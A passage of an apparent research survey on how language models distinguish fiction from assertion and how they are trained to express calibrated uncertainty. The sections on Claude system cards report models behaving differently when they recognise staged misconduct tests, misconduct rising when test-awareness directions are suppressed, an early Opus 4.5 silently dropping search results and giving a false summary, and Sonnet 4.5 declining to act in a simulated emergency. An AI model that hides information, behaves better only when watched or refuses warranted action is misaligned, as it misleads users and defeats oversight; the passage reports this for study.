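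One might avoid the problem of intent by detecting known falsehoods, meaning statements that contradict what the model believes, but one must then decide how to classify fiction. Smith and colleagues point out that one could count everything a role-playing model says as false, even when its character tells the truth, or deny that fictional sentences are false at all. The difficulty arises because "false" describes a sentence's content, while the detector is meant to identify what the model is doing with the sentence.

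### Believing a prompt or going along with it

Models sometimes seem to treat a false prompt as fact. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop this identity. After MASK role-plays, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing and describe itself almost always restored its real identity. Asking Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen or a much less plausible character did not have the same lasting effect as telling it that it was Qwen.

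They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed what Gemini believed. Identity is a favourable case for that conclusion, since much of a model's information about its identity comes from what people have told it. Gemini would resist a false claim about the capital of France more strongly. But its different responses to "you are" and "pretend you are" are good behavioural evidence that it distinguishes being informed from being asked to pretend, even when the false content is the same.

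Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to erase this distinction by getting a model to treat a false fact inside a special prompt tag like something it had learned in training. The original Qwen3-8B sometimes went along with the fact, but when it did, it almost always attributed the fact to the prompt, which is close to marking a premise with "suppose".

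They then fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents about many other false facts, with each document preceded by its false fact in the tag. Before this training, the model used the false fact without mentioning its source in 9% of its answers to simple questions about facts it had never trained on. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

Sutradhar and Roger checked whether the model still represented the facts as false by using a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of a model into the words they point towards. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared. When the original model processed a false fact and an answer that relied on it, these words appeared much more strongly than usual. In the fine-tuned model, they appeared about as strongly for a false fact in the tag as for a true one.

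This suggests that training removed the objection from the model's activations as well as from its text. It doesn't quite establish belief, because the lens test only covered words about falsity. A model that was pretending could also pass if it represented the frame as "pretend" and never labelled the individual claim "false". Searching the same activations for words such as "fictional" and "suppose" would help check for this. The fine-tuned model also abandoned claims more readily when challenged than models trained on one particular false fact, as one might expect if its acceptance depended partly on the prompt.

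### The assistant axis

A model might also represent which character is speaking. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for such a representation in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, such as lawyer, debugger, ghost and leviathan, and had the models answer 240 questions in each role. A judging model discarded answers that didn't sufficiently express the role. For each role, they then averaged the activations over all the words of the remaining answers, treating answers that took on the role completely separately from those in which the model still identified itself as an AI. A single role could therefore produce two vectors, and each model yielded between 377 and 463 in total. They also averaged the activations from answers the model gave as its ordinary self.

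The greatest source of variation among the role vectors ran from bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end to reviewers, evaluators and consultants at the other. The default assistant lay almost at the second end. On a scale where the two most extreme roles stood at 0 and 1, it was only 0.03 from the edge. Lu and colleagues then defined the assistant axis directly, as the difference between two averages:

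v = μ_default − μ_roles

The second average includes only the vectors from roles that the model fully adopted. The projection of the model's activations h onto the axis, ⟨h, v⟩, gives its position on that axis during a conversation. A high value means that the activations resemble those of the default assistant.

Steering showed that the axis affects behaviour. Unsteered models usually played a lawyer or a debugger while still identifying themselves as language models. When steered away from the assistant end of the axis, they more often took on the role completely. Qwen, for example, said it had been born in São Paulo when playing an economist. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma drifted into mystical, theatrical prose.

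Conversations can move a model along the axis without steering. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Requests for help with code or writing kept the models near the assistant end. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away from it, although nobody had asked the models to play a role. The content of a user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but hardly any of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply.

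In one conversation, the axis seems to have followed the kind of reply Qwen was giving rather than whether it was role-playing, so it would be a mistake to read the axis as a measure of pretence. A user told Qwen to play a broker who deals in insider information. The projection dropped, and it dropped further when the user asked about the character's background. When the user then asked for a series of explanations, the projection returned to the assistant's normal range, even though nobody had ended the role-play.

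This is unsurprising given how the axis is extracted. Subtracting the average role from the default assistant captures every difference between them, including tone, vocabulary and whether the speaker claims to be human. The axis therefore measures distance from the default character, which pretence often increases but doesn't have to. An assistant can write a story about an office while staying calm and methodical, and an upset user can draw it away from its usual manner without any fiction.

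That is still useful when a conversation slides somewhere without an announcement. In one simulated conversation, a user became convinced that he was discovering a new theory of machine sentience, and Qwen's encouragement grew as its projection fell. Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages while preventing the projection from falling below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2v, which raises the projection to 5. A projection above 5 stays as it is. With this cap, Qwen discussed the theory cautiously and stopped reinforcing the user's delusion. On prompts that use a role to extract harmful answers, the cap reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent without lowering performance on tests of ability. A similar cap might have helped the Canadian man who kept asking ChatGPT for a reality check. But it would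 work by keeping the model in a more careful character, whether or not the model recognised that the scene had become fiction.

The three models were not frontier models and did not use written reasoning. When Lu and colleagues steered base models towards the assistant end of the axis, the completions were more often in the voice of therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The axis may therefore begin as a representation of a certain kind of person, and post-training may then add the idea of being an AI.

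### Features for fake and fictional content

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* gives more direct evidence about frames. Anthropic's researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, to compare an early stage of post-training with the final model. They looked for features that had become more active on staged tests of misconduct. Among those that rose most, one responded to fake or suspicious content and another to fictional content and entities. The features hardly changed on ordinary documents.

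In one set of 100 staged scenarios, the model had a tempting chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The researchers measured the features only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested couldn't have caused the rise. Sonnet 4.5 made such remarks in more than 80 per cent of its replies and never misbehaved.

Anthropic then suppressed 14 directions that seemed related to recognising a test. Besides features, these included a direction obtained by subtracting activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". This is a cleaner contrast than the assistant axis, because the two sentences differ only in the frame they announce. Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them made it misbehave. A repeat of the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5, which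 Anthropic reports in that model's system card, gave weaker results:

| Staged test | Suppressing test-related directions | Suppressing random features |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, tempting scenarios | Misconduct rose from 0 to at most 8–9% | Misconduct stayed at 0 |
| Opus 4.5, simulated audits | Misconduct rose modestly | Similar but weaker rise |
| Opus 4.5, blackmail | Slight rise with some directions | No rise |
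| Opus 4.5, deceiving users and flattery | Worse with several directions, better with some | Sometimes changed scores as much |

For Sonnet 4.5, the random features rule out the explanation that any disturbance of that size makes the model misbehave. For Opus 4.5, that explanation probably accounts for part of the effect, as Anthropic concedes.

It is harder to say what the model stops representing when researchers suppress these directions. One example counts against the natural reading, that Sonnet 4.5 took the scene as real and behaved as it would outside a test. With the "fake or suspicious" feature suppressed, it trained on user data marked "do not use" and openly acknowledged that this broke the rules. Believing that the users were real should have given it more reason to obey.

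Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may simply cue the model's ethical principles, and admits that the directions might represent both awareness of tests and good conduct. It also found mostly compliance with harmful instructions and no pursuit of hidden goals. A loss of general suspicion would explain that pattern well. The "fake or suspicious" feature also responds to fabrications and promotes the word "fraud", so a model without it may be slower to detect that a request is dubious, whether the scene is real or staged.

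The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, raises the possibility that the model spots misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested. If so, it would do the same in real use. Mowshowitz thinks this should be fairly easy to test by suppressing the same directions on harmful requests from real users and seeing whether the model becomes more compliant there too.

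Without suppressing the features, Anthropic collected 1,000 replies to the tempting scenarios from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which occasionally misbehaved. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the features' activity predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance.

Two results from Opus 4.5 bear more closely on stories and roles. On three staged tests, a feature for "narrative storytelling prose" was among those whose activation rose most over post-training. Anthropic says the significance is unclear, but that the model may increasingly have regarded the scenarios as low-stakes stories. A feature for fraud and deception also became active during innocent role-play, when a user wanted to practise customer service calls for a training course. Anthropic could not tell whether the model was checking the role-play for deception or regarded it as deceptive. A third possibility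 is that the feature responds to assumed identities, which fraud and acting can both involve. In any case, a detector built on this feature would confuse acting with lying, much as MASK may do.

### What a model recognises and what it mentions

Developers can reduce how often a model talks about being tested without reducing its ability to recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute compared an early version of Opus 4.5 with Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic includes the findings in the Opus 4.5 card. Without written reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in 26.5 per cent of scenarios, compared with 12.7 per cent for Opus 4.5. When the institute asked directly, however, Opus 4.5 was slightly better at telling tests from real use.

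Similar gaps appear in later models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web page on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a scenario about sponsored content in which the output of a tool that puts activations into words described a test of advertising integrity, but the model's answer showed no sign of this. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish evaluations from real usage, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an online critique, argues that Anthropic still underestimates how often its models recognise tests, and that monitoring written reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down.

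These findings are good evidence that recent models represent something about the setting as a whole, but weaker evidence that they represent it as fictional. Clumsy formatting, a suspiciously convenient opportunity or a resemblance to published safety research may reveal that a scene is a test, and a model can detect all of these without representing that the people in the scene don't exist.

Tests become less reliable when a model recognizes them as tests. Anthropic chose not to report full results from its staged blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, according to a system card passage quoted by Simon Willison. The model had identified the scenarios as tests so often that Anthropic did not trust the results to show how it would behave in a real emergency.

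### Taking the real for the invented

A model that is good at spotting staged scenes may also mistake real scenes for staged ones when the two look alike. The UK AI Security Institute built simulated coding sessions that models struggled to distinguish from records of real use, at least on harmless tasks.

An early version of Opus 4.5 shows how this could harm a user. During an audit, the model searched for news about research into the inner workings of AI systems, and the auditor supplied invented reports that Anthropic had closed its team for this research in a scandal. The model left the reports out and gave the user a summary from memory, as if the search had found nothing unusual. Features for recognising and ignoring planted instructions were active, along with one for holding back one's true thoughts. The model was right to be suspicious, but if the reports had been genuine, the user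 would have received a false summary with no hint that anything was missing. The model would have served the user in either case by reporting the news along with its doubts.

When a model mistakes a real scene for an invented one, the harm depends on whether it thinks the scene is a test or a story. One of the simulated audits put Sonnet 4.5 in charge of a mine whose runoff was poisoning nearby villages. The model said this looked like a test and declined to play an autonomous system. If the mine had been real and the model had done nothing beyond refusing, the villagers would have been left without a warning. A model that takes a real scene for a story may instead do something harmful because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

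Training can also blur the line between real and fictional things. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various named things were "real or fictional" and recorded the probability p that the next word would favour "real". They used 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, either famous, like Hogwarts, or made up for the test, like the Ondari River. They then calculated

reality separation = average p for real things − average p for fictional things

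A perfect score is 1. Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of this separation, while the model trained to accept facts from a tag kept most of it.

But a single score can't show which error a model is making. For example, a hypothetical model that gives real things an average of 0.95 and fictional things 0.05 scores 0.9. Its score would fall to 0.5 if it treated fictional things as more likely to exist and gave them an average of 0.45, or if it treated real places and people as less likely to exist and gave them 0.55. Telling these errors apart requires reporting the two averages separately.

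Even then, the test covers only names. Novels set invented events in real places such as Paris, and a genuine email may mention a company absent from the model's training data. To measure how often models misclassify real scenes as invented, researchers would need records of real frauds, accidents and emergencies that look as contrived as the staged tests.

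## Training models to state uncertainty, and what readers make of it

Readers see a model's text but not its activations, so anything the model computes about its own reliability helps them only if the text conveys it, through a number, a word or some other sign, and they interpret that sign correctly. Developers can train models to convey uncertainty better by rewarding honest statements of confidence. Most of these rewards depend on whether an answer is right, so researchers apply them to questions with an answer key, not to stories or role-play.

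### Why an honest number scores best

Suppose a model's answer has a probability p of being right, and the model states a confidence q. The Brier penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q = p. If p is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.5 and 0.30 for stating 1. A scoring rule is called proper if stating the honest probability gives the best expected score.

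Squaring the error is essential here. If the penalty were the distance between q and the outcome, its expected value would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. When p is 0.7, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for an honest report of 0.7 and 0.30 for a report of 1, so training would teach the model to exaggerate its confidence.

The Brier penalty alone would still be a bad reward, because of the p(1 − p) that is left over. This term is zero for an answer that is sure to be wrong, so a model could give an absurd answer, state zero confidence and pay nothing. Damani and colleagues point out that earlier training methods based only on scoring rules invite this trick. They prevent it by adding a point for a correct answer, which gives essentially the same formula as averaging an exam score over all penalty thresholds:

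reward = y − (q − y)²

If the model reports q = p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which grows with p. The best policy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and report its probability honestly.

Not every proper rule can replace the Brier score in this formula. The logarithmic rule charges −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. With an honest q, the expected reward becomes

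p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65. Faced with a question it had only an even chance of getting right, a model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence and collect a reward of zero. Damani and colleagues show that a guarantee like theirs holds for other proper rules if the penalties are bounded.

### What the reward achieved

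Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where an answer requires facts from two different paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of those paragraphs, so that the model often lacked what it needed. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence. For comparison, they trained a second copy with a reward for correctness only, and tested both on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions:

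| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The new reward barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. But much of that improvement could come from learning the average success rate. A model that gave every HotpotQA answer a confidence of 0.62 would have a Brier score of about 0.235, and the trained model's score was 0.21. Its AUROC of 0.69 shows that it learned to tell some right answers from wrong ones, but the token probabilities of the correctness-only model's answers already reached 0.72. So on HotpotQA, training gave the model a way to express roughly as much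 information as its probabilities already contained. The advantage over other methods was clearer on the six unfamiliar datasets, where token probabilities and separately trained classifiers reached AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.60.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained for calibration to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the model trained only for correctness to write one, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar questions, the calibration-trained model's confidences in incompatible answers added up to more than 1, as they would if it gave London and Cambridge each a 60 per cent chance of being Babbage's birthplace.

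Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model with algebraically the same reward, written as 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. Accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5 to 35.8 per cent, while calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166, well below the 0.23 that a constant confidence of 0.358 would give, so this model learned to state higher confidence in answers that were more likely to be right. The share of wrong answers given with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6 to 3.9 per cent.

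### Models that never say they are unsure

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does at least occasionally. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per mathematics question from three small models, including Qwen3-8B. All three models stated one of a few high confidence values for nearly every answer, including wrong ones, and stated a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5 per cent of answers.

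To see why this slows learning, let πᵢ be the probability that the model states confidence value i, uᵢ the expected reward for that value, and J the average reward. The push that training gives to the raw score ηᵢ behind value i is

∂J/∂ηᵢ = πᵢ (uᵢ − J)

Suppose an answer has a 30 per cent chance of being right, and the model states a confidence of 0.95 in 99 attempts out of 100 and 0.3 in the other. Stating 0.3 earns a much better reward, but training pushes the model towards it about 25 times more weakly than if the model used both values equally often.

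Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward and compared its results on two sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy was 39.1 per cent lower on the harder set, but average confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower. They also report that AUROC didn't improve during training, yet in their final results the trained model had an AUROC of 0.82 across eight mathematics sets, compared with 0.72 for the untrained one. The reward seems to have helped the model recognise its errors, though less than it might have.

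Their remedy is a stage of supervised training before the reinforcement learning, to get the model used to stating a wide range of confidences. They sample 50 answers to each question and set the target confidence for an answer to

target = 0.5 × (share of the 50 answers that are right) + 0.5 × y

If the model solves a problem in 10 of 50 attempts, each right answer gets a target confidence of 0.6 and each wrong one 0.1. The average target is still 0.2, the model's success rate. The researchers then draw equal numbers of examples for each target value. They train the model to imitate the reasoning from right answers only, but to imitate the stated confidence from all answers.

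This extra stage helped with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried. With Damani and colleagues' reward, it cut calibration error from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on eight sets of questions about unfamiliar subjects. AUROC, which measures how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics but only from 0.69 to 0.71 on the unfamiliar subjects. The supervised stage on its own lowered AUROC on those subjects from 0.66 to 0.61.

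Supervised training fails when the examples express too little doubt. For *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) registered his plan and success criteria before he evaluated anything. He had the small model Gemma 3 4B answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and turned the number of right answers to each question into a confidence target, from 5 per cent for none to 95 per cent for ten. To avoid training the model on false answers, he kept only the 1,107 questions where its most frequent answer was right.

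That filter removed nearly all the low targets. The model learned to output a confidence of 95 per cent, and its AUROC on 1,000 new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Accuracy also fell, from 57.2 to 49.6 per cent, and under the registered plan the project should have stopped there. Cacioli then trained again without the filter, labelling the result as exploratory, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidences scored 0.501, so the gain depended on matching each confidence to its answer.

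The rescued model was still poorly calibrated. Its stated confidence was almost always either 5 or 95 per cent, but its answers were right 22.3 per cent of the time at 5 and 77.1 per cent at 95. Accuracy stayed at 49.7 per cent, so better self-assessment came with worse answers. Cacioli describes the method as teaching a model to report its own consistency, but he set the confidence targets by counting right answers, which requires an answer key. A model that repeated the same mistake ten times would be perfectly consistent and still get a target of 5 per cent. The model therefore learned to predict its own correctness, which is more useful than consistency, but it couldn't have learned this from its own samples alone.

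Better rewards may not make up for a model's limited information about its own errors. Yona and colleagues reviewed published figures for factual questions and found that confidence signals mostly have AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.85. In their example, a model that is wrong 25 per cent of the time could cut its error rate to 5 per cent by withholding doubtful answers, but it would also have to withhold more than half of its correct ones.

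### A marker in the middle of the reasoning

A confidence stated at the end comes too late to change the answer. Guo and colleagues therefore also trained a model to write an explicit "uncertain" marker while it was still reasoning, so that software could step in and look something up. Their reward depends on whether the final answer is right and whether the marker appeared:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
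|---|---|---|
| No marker | 5.0 | −2.0 |
| Marker | 3.5 | 0.0 |

If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score is 5p − 2(1 − p) without the marker and 3.5p with it. These are equal at p = 4/7. If writing the marker doesn't affect the answer, the best policy is to write it whenever the chance of being right is below about 57 per cent, so the marker works like a stated confidence with only two values.

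Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38 to 59 per cent after training. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7 to 28.5 per cent, but the model completed the required answer line only 58.9 per cent of the time before training, against 99.9 per cent after. If unfinished replies were counted as wrong, the untrained model got about 30 per cent of its finished answers right, so most of the gain in accuracy may come from finishing more answers.

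In a separate test, Guo and colleagues combined the marker with a small probe that used the model's activations around the marker to determine whether to start a search. After training, the system started a search for 576 of 653 wrong answers (88 per cent), compared with 128 of 848 (15 per cent) before training. Of the searches after training, 83 per cent concerned a wrong answer. But about seven in ten answers across the six sets were wrong, so most randomly chosen searches would also have concerned a wrong answer.

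Guo and colleagues describe the marker as flagging the step where the reasoning becomes unreliable. The reward is the same wherever the marker appears, so it doesn't directly train the model to mark that step. The model placed its first marker at many different points in its replies, and the probe could partly predict from the activations there whether the final answer would be wrong. Neither result shows that the marked step was the faulty one. To test that, one could correct the step just before the marker and see whether the answer improved more than after correcting some other step.

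### Putting the number into words

Most people don't attach percentages to their claims, and several groups have tried to calibrate ordinary wording instead. In 2024 Neil Band and colleagues trained a model to write whole paragraphs containing statements of confidence. They rewarded the model when a simulated reader could use the text to make calibrated predictions about related questions, rather than scoring the confidence the model stated.

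Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the model as it is and edit its answers afterwards. Language models playing the part of readers first estimate how likely an answer sounds. Since readers disagree, the researchers describe the result as a beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 with a mean μ and a concentration that is high when readers agree. They then correct the mean with a formula they have fitted to answers of known correctness:

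logit(μ′) = w × logit(μ) + b

Suppose that "The bridge opened in 1931" sounds 90 per cent certain, and that the fitted w and b give a corrected mean of 0.70. The software looks up hedges that readers interpret as about 70 per cent certain and prompts a language model to rewrite the sentence with one of them, perhaps as "The bridge probably opened in 1931."

Yeh and colleagues report improvements of up to 58 per cent in calibration and up to 66 per cent in what they call faithfulness, across five models and three sets of questions. The largest gains came on questions like those used to fit the formula. Their "faithfulness" measures how far a reader would have to revise her estimate on learning whether the answer was right, and does not depend on the model's intrinsic confidence.

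This measure, on which a lower score is supposed to be better, is not a proper scoring rule. When readers agree closely, the score is approximately (1 − μ)/(2μ) for a right answer and μ/(2(1 − μ)) for a wrong one. For an answer with a 90 per cent chance of being right, the expected score is 0.50 if the wording conveys μ = 0.90 and 0.30 if it conveys μ = 0.75. A method could therefore improve its score by making well-founded claims sound too doubtful. The gains in calibration are better evidence because they don't depend on this measure.

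Faithful calibration, meaning that a model's wording matches its intrinsic confidence, is a different goal. Liu and colleagues pursued it in *MetaFaith* with prompts alone, whereas RLMF, the metacognitive feedback study behind the cMFG* score, uses reinforcement learning. The two goals conflict when a model gives the same wrong opening date for the bridge every time. A reward for faithfulness favours stating that date flatly, while a Brier reward pushes the model towards expressing doubt. The Brier reward is more useful to a reader who wants to know when the bridge opened, provided that what the model learns from it carries over to questions about bridges.

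### What readers conclude from an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a model's answers convey its confidence to readers. The researchers showed 301 native English speakers in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions, mostly too hard for people without special training, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. Participants did not see the models' confidence, which the researchers computed from token probabilities.

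In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations as the models normally write them. Their estimates barely separated right answers from wrong ones:

| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On the multiple-choice questions, readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were. The selection of questions probably exaggerates this overestimate. The researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55 per cent of its questions and PaLM 2 on 50 per cent. Readers used to seeing these models answer easier questions would expect too much. The selection wouldn't explain the low AUROCs, though, because these depend only on how readers rank the answers.

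In the second experiment, 179 other participants read explanations that the researchers had varied. Each began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and was either long, short or just that opening and the answer. Readers' confidence rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure", and the data were more than 100 times as likely under a real difference as under none. Longer explanations also raised confidence, but didn't help readers recognise errors. AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare openings, a difference that could easily be chance. A model can therefore seem more certain when it gives longer explanations, even if its hedges stay the same.

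Steyvers and colleagues then simulated explanations whose opening always matched the model's confidence. They did this by keeping only the judgements where it did, such as those of a "not sure" explanation for an answer in which the model had low confidence. Among these, readers' estimates were better calibrated than in the first experiment and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging, but nobody in the study spent time with a model whose hedges were reliable. As people got used to such hedges, they might trust them more or stop noticing them.

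Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves, and matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't make their choices more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful does little to help someone who has no better answer and can't look one up.

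### Whether people act on a hedge

The exact phrase can make a large difference to whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often they did so after various openings:

| Opening | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
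| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the rates are multiples of 4 per cent, as one would expect from about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance. The gap between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large for that. About two thirds of people relied on "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence, so many readers will rely on an answer that comes without a warning.

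Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested how hedges affect decisions in a registered experiment with 404 people. Participants answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers opened with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. They also answered more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. Less personal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

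The gain in accuracy contrasts with Steyvers and colleagues' result, perhaps because the tasks differed. Doubt about an answer is more useful to someone who can check it or already has some idea of the truth. The model also has to express doubt about the answers that are more likely to be wrong. If it said "I'm not sure" mostly when it was correct, the same loss of trust would make its users less accurate.

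### When "very likely" means something else

Even a consistent hedge can mislead if the model and the reader attach different probabilities to it. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered human interpretations of 115 phrases from earlier psychology studies, averaging 336 ratings per phrase. They prompted models to use such phrases in their answers and scored each answer by the probability people attached to its phrase. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, the scores predicted correctness better than chance. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where the AUROC was 0.41, so the answers that sounded surer were more often wrong.

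They then replaced the human values with numbers fitted to each model. For every phrase, they searched for the value that best predicted whether answers containing it were right. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, some of the results were far from the human values:

| Phrase | Fitted value for GPT-4o | Human value |
|---|---|---|
| "sure" | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| "I think" | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| "almost certain" | 0.68 | 0.92 |
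| "very likely" | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| "likely" | 0.00 | 0.66 |

The fitted values in the table describe how often GPT-4o was right when it used a phrase, not how it understands the phrase. They therefore don't establish Duan and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4o and people mean different things by these words. A forecaster whose "very likely" predictions come true a third of the time may understand the phrase but be overconfident.

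The fitted values also look fragile. Taken literally, the value for "likely" would mean that GPT-4o is always wrong when it uses the word, which is implausible. "Very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all received exactly 0.355, and "confident", "positive" and "sure" all received 0.839, which suggests that the method had few examples of each phrase. It was fitted on only 300 questions from each set. The general finding, that fitted values predict correctness better than human ones, is more secure because it held for several models and question sets. On the mathematics problems, fitting raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.41 to about 0.6, which is still a weak signal.

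## Whether a confidence signal can separate simulation from assertion

Better training could in principle make a model's stated confidence reliable. But even if every sentence a model wrote came with a perfectly calibrated probability of being true, a reader would still need to know which sentences the model was asserting.

### Four sentences and one number

One user asks a model for a short story set in Paris. Another asks when a bridge opened and where to read about it. The table shows two sentences from each reply. The examples and probabilities are invented.

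| Sentence | Where it appears | Probability of truth | Does the model assert it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Inspector Morel lived above a bakery." | The story | 0.01 | No |
| "The Seine flows through Paris." | The story | 0.99 | No |
| "The bridge probably opened in 1931." | The answer | 0.60 (for the date) | Yes, as a guess |
| "Hallberg describes the opening in *Northern Bridges* (1987)." | The answer | 0.01 | Yes |

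The line about Morel has the same probability as the citation of Hallberg's book, which doesn't exist, but the model asserts only the citation. A rule that uses only probability has to treat them alike, so it will get one of them wrong. High probability doesn't indicate assertion either, since the simulated line about the Seine is more probable than the asserted guess about the bridge.

The numbers in the table are already calibrated, so better calibration would not help separate simulation from assertion. Calibration requires only that about 1% of the sentences rated 0.01 be true, whether they come from stories or false references. In Frege's terms, the probability belongs to a sentence's content, which stays the same when its force changes.

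Other confidence measures have similar problems. Semantic entropy could be high for both lines, because the model might change both Morel's address and the reference if it generated them again. Kumaran's measurements of readiness to commit covered only plain questions.

One could object that the line about Morel deserves a probability near 1 because it is true in the story. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, describe the same ambiguity in "Harry Potter is a teenage wizard", which could be a claim about a real person or about the books. If we read the line about Morel as a claim about the story, the probabilities do separate it from the citation. But that reading assumes the sentence belongs to a story, which has to be decided before anyone can say what the probability refers to.

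### Where low confidence reveals invention

A confidence signal is most useful where answers are already understood to be assertions, such as at a reference desk where every question calls for facts. There, decisive wording combined with a low probability suggests that the model has invented something without marking it as invention. Software could subtract the probability from the decisiveness and flag large gaps. If "probably" has a decisiveness of 0.7, the guess about the bridge has a gap of 0.1, while the citation has a gap of 0.99.

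Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, found good evidence that such inventions can be detected from a model's activations. They had models write long answers to fact-seeking prompts, including requests for references and for details of court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for the names, dates and citations in each answer and labelled them as supported or unsupported. The researchers used these labels to train a probe that scores each token as the model writes it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe separated invented items from real ones with an AUROC of 0.87, or 0.90 when they also trained small additions to the model, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy.

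The labels contain errors. In a separate test, the labelling procedure caught only 81 per cent of planted mistakes and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of unchanged items. Even so, the probe is a much better guide than models' stated confidence.

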